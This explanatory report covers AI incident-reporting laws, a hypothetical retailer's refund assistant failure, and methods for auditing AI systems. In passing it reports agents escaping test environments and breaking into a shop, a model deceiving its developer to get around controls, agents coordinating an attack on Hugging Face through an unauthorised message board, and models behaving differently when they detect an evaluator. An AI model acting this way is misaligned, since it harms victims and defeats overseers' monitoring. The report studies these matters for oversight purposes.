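| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | A serious incident | 15 days after awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened, or the AI Office | Applies formally, but has almost no practical effect before December 2027 |
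| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force |
| GDPR, Article 33 | The company that decides how and why to use the data | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after awareness, where feasible | Data protection authority | In force |
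| GDPR, Article 34 | The same company | A breach that probably creates a high risk for people | Without undue delay | The people affected | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | In force since 1 January 2026 |
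| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of similar models | A safety incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of four harms: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper points out that many of these terms are vague or undefined.

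The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 lists misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as possible incidents or malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. Silent degradation could therefore qualify as a malfunction, but a provider has to report it only if it leads to one of the four harms. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the final guidance was due in August 2025, and the Commission had still not published it in July 2026.

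The reporting duty in *Article 73* of the EU AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which delayed the logging duties, postponed only three sections of the Act, none of which includes Article 73. But one of those sections contains the rules that make a system high-risk. Until those rules start, in December 2027 at the earliest, the reporting duty covers practically no systems.

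Under the amending law, a company that develops both a high-risk system and the model it is built on generally reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority. Article 73 limits double reporting. Providers of some high-risk systems already have equivalent duties under other EU laws, so under the AI Act they need to report only infringements of fundamental rights.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models got no such delay, and the National Law Review warned companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning potential for large-scale harm, if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, lists deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15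 for other serious harm. Providers then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

California's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
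- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

California's law counts a risk as "catastrophic" if, for example, a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. New York's amended law largely follows California's approach, but gives developers three days to report an incident instead of 15. Zhang and Kodama (2025), in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, see the EU's code, American state laws and Chinese practice converging on written safety policies for frontier models, but reporting deadlines have converged much less.

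### One event, several clocks

Suppose an AI developer's agent escapes from a test, breaks into a French online shop and copies 5,000 customer records. The shop must notify the French data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, even though it has never used the agent. If the model counts as posing systemic risk, the EU's code gives the developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

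California's law may not require a report, because nobody was injured and the damage is far below $1 billion. The developer would have to report the incident only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes. If the agent had broken into a bank instead, DORA would also require a notice within four hours of the bank classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the bank became aware of it.

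These periods may also start on different days. The shop might notice the intrusion a week before the developer does, or learn of it only when the developer calls. One employee should therefore keep a list of every deadline, with when each period started and the reason for choosing that time.

### When a gradual failure starts the clock

None of these deadlines starts when the harm begins. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, considers a company aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data, and allows a short investigation first. Under Article 73, a provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within 15 days of becoming aware of the serious incident. The deadline can therefore pass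 before anyone knows the cause. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link.

Suppose the retailer starts using its assistant in January 2028 to decide who may buy on credit. The Act would probably treat the retailer as the system's provider, because it built the assistant on another company's model and put it into service under its own name. Over three months, the assistant refuses a growing share of applicants from one ethnic minority. Monitoring raises an alert on 3 April, a larger sample confirms the pattern on 10 April, and replays link it to a new document index on 24 April.

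If the 15 days start with the alert, they end on 18 April, before the replays have found a cause. If they start when staff confirm the pattern, they end on 25 April. A single alert may be a false alarm, so the retailer can fairly argue for the later date, but a regulator could disagree. The earlier date is safer. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, so the retailer can describe the pattern by 18 April and explain the cause later. The GDPR also lets companies provide information in stages.

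The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by an industry group, warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. Staged reports address much of this concern. But they still leave companies with a perverse incentive not to look for failures, because a company that measures quality every day becomes aware of failures sooner, and so has to report them sooner, than one that never checks.

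*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a reporting trigger that doesn't require proven harm. Before releasing a frontier model, a provider would write a "national security case" stating its claims about the system's safety. It would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakened one of those claims. This suits gradual failures better, because evidence of a decline would be enough. For an ordinary business, though, it could produce many useless reports. If the retailer claimed 95% accuracy and filed a report whenever ten or more of a day's 100 graded answers were wrong, it would file about ten reports a year even if the assistant hadn't changed, unless staff confirmed each alert first.

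### Changing the system before informing the authorities

After a provider reports a serious incident, Article 73 requires it to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Without this rule, a provider could rebuild the document index on the first day and leave regulators unable to test whether the old one caused the harm.

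The rule requires the provider to inform the authorities, but does not explicitly require it to wait for permission. It refers to investigations, so read literally it does not forbid emergency containment. But the same action can serve as both investigation and containment. Rolling back the index, for example, may stop unfair refusals and also show engineers whether the index was responsible.

The retailer can satisfy both aims by acting in this order:

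1. Run the evidence script from the playbook.
2. Remove the assistant's permission to decide credit applications, and send them to staff.
3. Email the authority a short description of any change planned for the assistant itself.
4. Make the change and record the exact time.

The second step stops the harm without altering the prompt, index or model, so the third step doesn't delay containment. If the only way to protect people in danger is to change the system, the retailer should do so immediately and then tell the authority exactly what it changed. A regulator might not accept this reading, but the saved copies would reduce the damage to the evidence. Replays on a test copy avoid this problem because they don't change the live system.

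### Two versions of the refund assistant's failure

Suppose the retailer sells to customers in the EU and California. In one version of the failure, a software fault makes the assistant show 40 customers' names, addresses and orders to other customers. In the other, the assistant gives about 1,000 people the wrong refund deadline and refuses some valid refunds, but exposes no data.

| Duty | Personal data exposed | Only wrong answers and decisions |
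|---|---|---|
| GDPR report to the authority | Yes, unless a risk to the customers is unlikely | No |
| GDPR notice to customers | Yes, if the risk is high | No |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No, because ordinary customer service is not a high-risk use | No, for the same reason |
| AI Act, Article 55 | None for the retailer; the model's provider may have to report if its own fault caused serious harm | None for the retailer, and almost certainly none for the provider |
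| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No |

If the retailer becomes aware of the exposure at 15:00 on Tuesday 1 December, it has until 15:00 on Friday 4 December to report it. For most customers, there is little risk in a stranger seeing their address and shoe order, but the same mistake could be extremely dangerous for someone hiding from a violent former partner. The retailer can't tell which customers are in that position, so it should warn all 40 straight away.

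The second version affects 25 times as many people and costs some of them money, yet none of these laws requires the retailer to report it to anyone. The GDPR still requires the retailer to correct false personal data, such as the wrong date in the boots customer's memory note. Consumer law may entitle customers to their refunds, and regulators can act against misleading statements, but neither sets a general deadline for telling people that an earlier answer was wrong.

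### What providers and deployers must tell each other

A provider that handles personal data on the retailer's behalf must tell the retailer about a breach without undue delay. The European Data Protection Board recommends counting the retailer's 72 hours from that notice. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, deployers that identify a serious incident will have to inform the provider immediately, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. This duty covers only high-risk systems and starts in December 2027 at the earliest.

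Neither rule covers a server fault that only makes answers worse, so the retailer needs a contract that does. In the column *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advises companies to include AI incident response in their vendor agreements. If the contract promises notice only of a "security incident", a provider with serving bugs like Anthropic's in 2025 would not have to notify its customers. It would be better to require notice of any fault that has materially changed the outputs the retailer received.

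The contract could require the provider to notify the retailer within 24 hours of confirming such a fault, even if it doesn't yet know the cause, and to send updates every two days. In return, the retailer should report unexplained failures to the provider, with request IDs, times, the measured error rate and the baseline, but without customers' personal details. The provider can then check whether its other customers have the same problem. If none do, the cause is more likely to be in the retailer's prompt or documents.

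### Telling customers that an answer was wrong

Official advice on notices mostly covers other events. Edwards (2026), in *CISA, Partners Issue Guidance on Outage Communications*, reports that the FBI, CISA and foreign partner agencies published guidance in September 2026 to help service providers communicate during outages. Customers usually notice an outage themselves, but a status page message won't help someone who believed the wrong refund deadline and doesn't know anything happened. A public statement like OpenAI's account of its sycophantic update has a similar weakness, because individual users can't tell from it which replies to distrust.

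The retailer should write to each customer directly and say what was wrong, what is right and what to do next. For example:

> On 14 November, our online assistant told you that you had 30 days to return a faulty product. The correct limit was 60 days. You can return the product until 31 January, even if the 60 days have already passed. If you reply to this email, a member of staff will help you.

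The later date matters because some customers will have missed the real deadline after trusting the false one. For EU customers, the notice should add that the retailer's refund policy doesn't replace their two-year legal guarantee on faulty goods. The notice doesn't need to explain why the model made the mistake.

Deciding who should receive the notice is harder. A search of the traces finds most of the roughly 1,000 people who received the wrong deadline, and they should get the message above. The retailer can send a version that begins "If our assistant told you..." to the about 9,000 other people who asked about faulty goods during the ten-day fault. This will puzzle some people who received a correct answer, but an unnecessary email about returns does little harm. A company correcting medical advice would have to be more selective, because a vague warning could frighten patients into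 stopping a treatment they need.

Customers who were wrongly refused need an explanation and either a payment or a new decision. Some may not receive the notice, so the retailer should track how many emails bounce and phone the customers who lost the most if they don't reply.

### Voluntary reports and public databases

The practices from NIST, NSA and CISA for reporting a control incident to affected parties, the government and the public are voluntary. Frontier developers also share information privately through the Frontier Model Forum about vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats against models, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. The Forum distinguishes this continuous exchange from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after an event. It takes no part in mandatory reporting, and it warns governments against rules under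 which sharing information could accidentally trigger a duty to report, since companies might then share less. A retailer's wrong refund deadlines would fall outside all three of the Forum's subjects.

Public databases cover a wider range of events. The best known are the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which collects news articles. The European Commission wants its reporting rules to fit with the OECD's work, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*.

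Both databases depend heavily on the press, so they contain what journalists discover and consider interesting. They are likely to include an agent that deletes a company's database in nine seconds, but not a chatbot that misstates a refund deadline for ten days. Famous companies and English-language cases are probably overrepresented. The databases also don't record how often people use each system without trouble. If reports double in a year, AI may have become less reliable, more people may be using it, or more reporters may be writing about it.

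Even severe incidents can stay out of public records. Johnson reports that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have occurred in the summer of 2026, far more than the companies have described. The databases are therefore useful for drill scenarios but unreliable for estimating failure rates. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual summaries of the reports it receives. This will reduce the dependence on journalists, but only for the most serious incidents.

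The agencies' practices have also drawn criticism. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that they leave victims outside the developer's organisation dangerously exposed. Parnes co-founded Mitiga, a company that sells incident response services, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, the objection has some merit. Most of the practices concern the developer's own controls, monitors and evidence, and because they are voluntary, they give a hacked company no right to that evidence. The company has its own server logs but can't see the agent's instructions or the rest of its actions.

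The guidance partly addresses this. It asks developers to coordinate with affected parties and to create channels through which outsiders can report a control incident. A hacked company can also use ordinary cybersecurity guidance to secure its own network. But a reporting channel helps only a victim who already knows whose agent broke in. If the French shop sees only an unfamiliar address in its logs, it depends on the developer to contact it first.

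## How to audit an AI system and its incident response

Everything the retailer knows about its assistant's failures comes from its own staff, who have reasons to judge their own work favorably. An audit gives managers, customers and regulators an assessment from someone who doesn't run the system.

### Why auditors often test an automated control only once

An IT auditor checks that a control exists, that its design would stop the problem, and that it worked throughout the period under review. For example, a company may have a rule that no refund can exceed the value of the order. The auditor finds the rule in the payment software and reads it to see whether it also covers several small refunds on one order. One attempt to refund $90 on an $80 order is often enough to test that the rule worked all year, because ordinary code treats every such request the same way unless somebody changes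 the code. The auditor therefore spends more time on the change records than on the rule. AS 2201, the US standard for auditing financial controls, lets auditors rely on a previous year's test of an automated control if the control hasn't changed and the company controls program changes properly.

Auditors test a sample when people carry out a control, because a clerk who checked orders carefully in March may have rushed in October. Some of the assistant's controls look automated but can be inconsistent in the same way. The injection filter is a model, and it may stop a hidden instruction but miss the same instruction in other words. *AI Risk and Mitigation* (Alexiou, 2024), an article for the auditors' association ISACA, describes a chatbot that correctly classified an overworked employee as unhappy from a sarcastic remark, but classified the employee as happy when the reply was simply "Sure,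 I can work". One passed test shows that such a control can work, but not how often it does.

If an auditor tests 59 random cases and finds no failures, the zero-failure formula that engineers use to prove a fix supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 5%, at 95% confidence. That may be enough for many office controls, but for the assistant it would allow up to 25 wrong refunds a day out of 500. A sample of 25, which is common in IT audits, supports only a claim of below about 11%. If one case fails, the auditor needs 93 cases to support the 5% claim.

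The source of the sample matters as much as its size. The refund deadline error, for example, lasted ten days and affected one in ten replies about faulty goods.

| Where the auditor draws 59 replies | Chance of finding at least one wrong deadline |
|---|---|
| All subjects, from the ten days of the fault | 26% |
| Faulty goods only, from the whole year | 15% |
| Faulty goods only, from the ten days of the fault | 99.8% |

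An auditor doesn't know in advance which ten days to examine. But the shortened prompt had its own version number, so an auditor who samples each prompt version and each important subject separately would probably find the error.

### Systems, claims and access

Much of today's method goes back to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues. They proposed an internal audit in five stages: scoping, mapping the system and the people responsible, collecting documents, testing, and reflecting on whether the remaining risks are acceptable. A company's own auditors can do this before launch, when managers can still cancel the product. But *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that outsiders rarely see internal audit results and tend not to trust them. The retailer could have its own auditors prepare the evidence and an outside firm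 test it.

The auditor starts by listing the systems and their versions. The retailer may think it has one assistant when it also has a phone app with an older prompt, a staff version with a higher refund limit, and separate models that filter messages and grade replies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "portfolio blindness" for an audit that covers the best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. To find systems that staff forgot, the auditor can compare the list with the provider's invoices and the accounts that can issue refunds. For each system, the list should give every version of the model, prompt, index, guardrails and permissions, with dates.

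Then the auditor decides which claims to test. Alexiou advises settling first whether the audit covers one system or the company's general controls over AI. An auditor can test the claim that "fewer than 1% of replies about return deadlines contradict the policy in force that day", but "the assistant is accurate" is too vague to test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, takes the same approach to auditing AI developers. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) has the developer state its safety claims and the evaluators try to verify or disprove them.

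A company that writes its own claims may choose only those it can meet. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to set their own measures and to widen the audit as problems emerge. At the retailer, the auditor should add a claim about wrongly refused refunds, because the retailer saves money on them and so has less reason to look for them.

The claims determine how much access the auditor needs. Most later proposals build on the argument in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues. An auditor who can only send questions and read replies has to find by chance a question that causes a failure. An auditor with access to the model's internals can search for such questions mathematically, or retrain the model slightly to see whether it still has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use. Casper and colleagues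 also argued for access to code, documents and the developer's own test results.

| Access | What the auditor can test | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether replies to test questions are right, and how much they vary | What past customers received, and whether the test version matches the live one |
| Logs and documents too | Error rates in real conversations, changes, approvals and past incidents | Abilities or weaknesses that nobody's questions have revealed |
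| Model internals too | Hidden abilities, and inputs designed to defeat the model's safeguards | How staff and surrounding software behave, unless the auditor examines them as well |

Logs and documents are enough to check most claims about the refund assistant. The retailer can't inspect the provider's model, so for claims about the model itself, the auditor has to rely on an audit of the provider, if one exists, and should note this in the report.

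Auditors also need to interview staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). An engineer can explain in five minutes why a prompt changed twice in one day.

### Testing behaviour, records and controls

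The auditor should keep the test questions secret, so that staff can't tune the assistant to them, and ask each one several times. Repetition helps separate types of fault, though the audit still needs a wide range of questions. If the assistant answers a question wrongly ten times out of ten, the error probably has a fixed cause, such as an outdated document. A single test would often miss an error that occurs once in ten runs.

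A good average can hide poor treatment of one group. To check for this, the auditor can write 400 valid refund requests, each in two versions, one in fluent English and one with mistakes typical of learners. Suppose the assistant refuses eight of the fluent versions and 26 of the learner versions. The overall rate of wrong refusals is 4.25%, which would meet a 5% limit, but the rate for learners is 6.5%. If the assistant refused 22 requests only in the learner version and four only in the fluent one, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 2,000 times.

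Test questions should come from ordinary customer accounts, because a model may behave differently if it recognises an auditor. Krywko reports that in August researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models identical tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't. Chiodo recommends sampling a model's behaviour when there is no sign that it has detected an observer, and the retailer's stored traces make this easy. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of past use don't help anyone anticipate new problems. The auditor should therefore use invented questions as well as the traces.

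Much of the normal IT audit still applies to data and change records. Alexiou lists permissions, separation of duties, and change and incident management among the controls that carry over, but adds that training data now needs as much protection as code. The retailer hasn't trained a model, so its policy documents and system prompt need that protection instead. The auditor should work backwards from the traces to the approvals. If the traces contain 17 different system prompts and the change log has 15, somebody changed the prompt twice without approval. An auditor who started from the log would see only approved changes and miss those two.

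Guardrails need a different kind of test because attackers don't choose their messages at random. A filter may block 59 known attacks and still let through every attack in another language. Even if a filter stops 99% of attempts, someone who tries 100 unrelated variations will probably get through. The auditor should have skilled testers adapt their attacks as they learn how the filter behaves. The testers should also send legitimate messages that resemble attacks, because a filter that blocks everything would pass a test of only attacks.

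To test human review, the auditor can slip 30 invalid refunds from test accounts into the clerks' queue, with payouts blocked. If the clerks approve six, they miss about 20% of invalid refunds, though with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from 8% to 39%. The auditor can also check how long reviews take. A clerk who approved 120 refunds in ten minutes averaged five seconds on each, too little time to compare the order date with the policy.

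### Reporting a result that can expire

Suppose the auditor reads 600 random replies about return deadlines from a three-month period and finds two wrong. The measured rate of 0.33% is well below the claimed limit of 1%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 1.05%. The auditor can't confirm or disprove the claim without reading more replies, so the report should call the result inconclusive.

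The report should also set out when the result stops being valid. Brundage and colleagues propose that a conclusion lapse automatically once its main assumptions no longer hold. For the refund assistant, it might read:

> Between 1 March and 31 May, fewer than 1.1% of the assistant's replies about return deadlines were wrong, at 95% confidence. This conclusion covers replies in English from one model version and system prompts SP-51 to SP-53. It expires on 30 November, or earlier if the retailer changes the model, prompt or returns policy without passing the attached retest.

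The retest keeps trivial edits from invalidating the audit. An employee who corrects a spelling mistake in the prompt can rerun the auditor's questions that evening. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors haven't yet agreed how large a change must be to require a new audit.

### Auditing the incident response

A retailer can have a thorough playbook and still be unable to follow it. In their October practices, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend working with independent outside auditors and evaluators when preparing for incidents. The auditor can learn the most from four practical checks.

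| Check | Evidence that passes | Evidence that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild ten past interactions | Staff produce all ten complete traces within a working day, and the payments match the ledger | A trace is missing, nobody kept the text of an old prompt, or the explanation depends on someone's memory |
| Plant a known fall in quality | An alert within five days, followed by extra grading that confirms the fall | No alert, or an alert that nobody opened |
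| Order a rollback | Within the time set in the playbook, every new trace shows the old version, and the fixed test questions get their earlier score | The old version no longer exists, some servers keep the new one, or only an absent engineer knows the procedure |
| Follow one closed incident to its permanent test | The test fails when engineers put the fault back, passes when they remove it, and ran before the latest release | No test exists, the test passes with the fault present, or someone has switched it off |

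The auditor should pick the ten interactions from the payment ledger and from customers' emails, because a sample drawn from the stored traces would miss any interaction that left no trace. At least one should be several months old, and at least two should be refusals. Rebuilding all ten would be weak statistical evidence, since up to 26% of interactions could still be impossible to rebuild. The check is better at exposing general problems, such as a policy index that staff overwrite each week.

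The auditor can simulate a drop in quality without misleading customers by using software to replace some correct answers with wrong ones, only in the copies sent to graders. Suppose this raises the error rate from 5% to 10%. If staff grade 100 answers a day and ten errors trigger an alert, the alert has a 55% chance of going off on any given day and a 98% chance of going off within five days. If it doesn't go off in five days, something is probably wrong with the grading or the alert. One senior manager has to know about the exercise so they can stop staff from writing to customers about errors that never happened.

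In a related pilot exercise, the outside testing group METR found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

Staff can do the rollback during a quiet hour, for a small share of customers, after checking that the old prompt doesn't contain outdated rules. The auditor should ask the provider to show that the previous version of the model still runs.

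For the closed incident, the auditor follows the records from the first complaint through the severity score, containment, corrections to customers and watch period. Because this covers only incidents that somebody declared, the auditor should also read 50 complaints that staff filed under "other" and apply the retailer's own criteria to them. Three complaints about the same wrong deadline in one week would mean that triage had failed, even if the retailer handled its declared incidents well.

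### What ISO certificates cover

Many companies will offer a certificate instead of test results. Three international standards are relevant, and buyers can easily misread what each one certifies.

| Standard | Who must meet it | What it covers | What it doesn't show about the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Any organisation | A management system for information security, including risk assessment, access control and incident handling | Whether replies are correct or fair |
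| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | A management system for AI, including responsibilities, impact assessments, data and monitoring | Whether the error rate is below any particular level |
| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | Bodies that audit and certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 | The competence, impartiality and procedures of those bodies | Anything at all, because it applies to the certifier |

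A management system is the set of policies, roles and routines a company uses to run an area of its work. If the retailer has an AI policy, a named owner for the assistant, a risk assessment and a procedure for correcting problems, it could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even while the assistant gives 100 customers a day the wrong deadline. A good certification auditor would ask for evidence that the monitoring works, but the standard sets no maximum error rate.

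The certificate is still useful because it makes it more likely that records exist and that someone is responsible, which would shorten every step of the audit described above. A customer who relies on it should read its scope, since it may cover the retailer's head office systems but not the assistant. Certificates usually last three years, with yearly checks, and the assistant's prompt may change dozens of times in that period.

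### Audits of frontier developers in 2026

The retailer's auditor can't look inside the provider's model, and audits of the companies that develop the most capable models are still at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Length and access | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
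| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several model versions and some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, test logs, decision records and staff interviews | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, staff and decisions | Deception that also compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
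| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; also hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible as of January 2026. It also describes its cost estimates as very uncertain. It lists METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models among the first AAL-1 audits.

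Two later assessments each covered one model or one incident, so neither can support a conclusion about OpenAI as a whole. In June METR (2026) published an outside evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without the usual safeguards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face through a message board that nobody had authorised.

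After the Hugging Face attack, the debate moved towards placing evaluators inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own evaluations detect deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months.

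Lawmakers have begun to require AI audits. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Illinois enacted a law in 2026 that requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on access and publication. California will convene groups to write standards for auditors and will allow only those on a state register to sell AI audits. Virginia is studying a licensing system.

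At the federal level, the commitments are voluntary. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They have set no deadline for the auditor to finish.

### Objections to AI auditing

Critics worry that an audit can make weak practice look respectable. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose financial auditors failed to stop enormous frauds. They also describe a lasting gap in expectations, in which the public believes an audit rules out fraud while auditors accept a more modest task. The retailer could advertise its assistant as "independently audited" after 59 clean cases. Assurance levels are meant to prevent this by showing how thorough the audit was, but many customers will never look past the word "audited".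 Publishing the actual counts, including claims the auditor couldn't confirm, is a better protection because a result such as "two wrong replies in 600" is hard to exaggerate.

Auditors of frontier systems also lack accepted and sufficiently detailed standards, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. AEF-1, an early standard for evaluators, covers matters such as conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the result. It can make auditors more honest, but it doesn't settle how safe a model has to be. The lack of a safety standard is a serious problem for an auditor who must decide whether a model could help someone build a weapon. It matters much less for the refund deadline, because the retailer's own policy provides the standard. Auditors can therefore do useful work on specific claims like this one while experts still disagree about general ones.

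An update can also make an audit out of date. Anthropic made its three harmful changes to Claude Code within about six weeks in 2026, so an audit in February would have missed them all. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should match the timing of each check to how fast its subject changes. Auditors could review management once or twice a year, examine each major release or serious incident as it happens, and use software to monitor the model's behaviour continuously.

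Continuous auditing makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. Chiodo warns that auditors with a desk and a badge start going to staff drinks on Fridays and find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Auditors may also have to judge monitoring they helped to design. A company could reduce these risks by rotating the auditors and having a separate team write the conclusions. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would also require someone other than the audited company to fund the audit. For the refund assistant, a cheaper solution is to send the auditor a daily copy of the grades and version numbers, so the auditor can spot a change without working in the retailer's office.

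The hardest objection to answer is that auditors depend on the audited firm for access. METR disclosed that it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that both companies tried to control what auditors could publish, and that OpenAI defended cuts as protecting confidential information. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes principles that include giving the company time to fix problems before publication. Some delay is reasonable because it keeps attackers from using a newly found flaw, but it can also hide an embarrassing result until the company has released its next model.

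The embedded pilots soon ran into this problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive. In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. Outside researchers quoted in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

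Apollo had negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Such a right lets an auditor warn readers that an audit was narrow, but it doesn't widen the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, much as financial auditors qualify their opinion when a client withholds records. This gives the company a reason to cooperate if it needs the audit. A developer that volunteered for an audit can end the arrangement, but one covered by the Illinois law must be audited every year. The retailer can put similar pressure on its provider by making access for auditors a condition of renewing the contract, although a provider might rather lose a small customer than agree.
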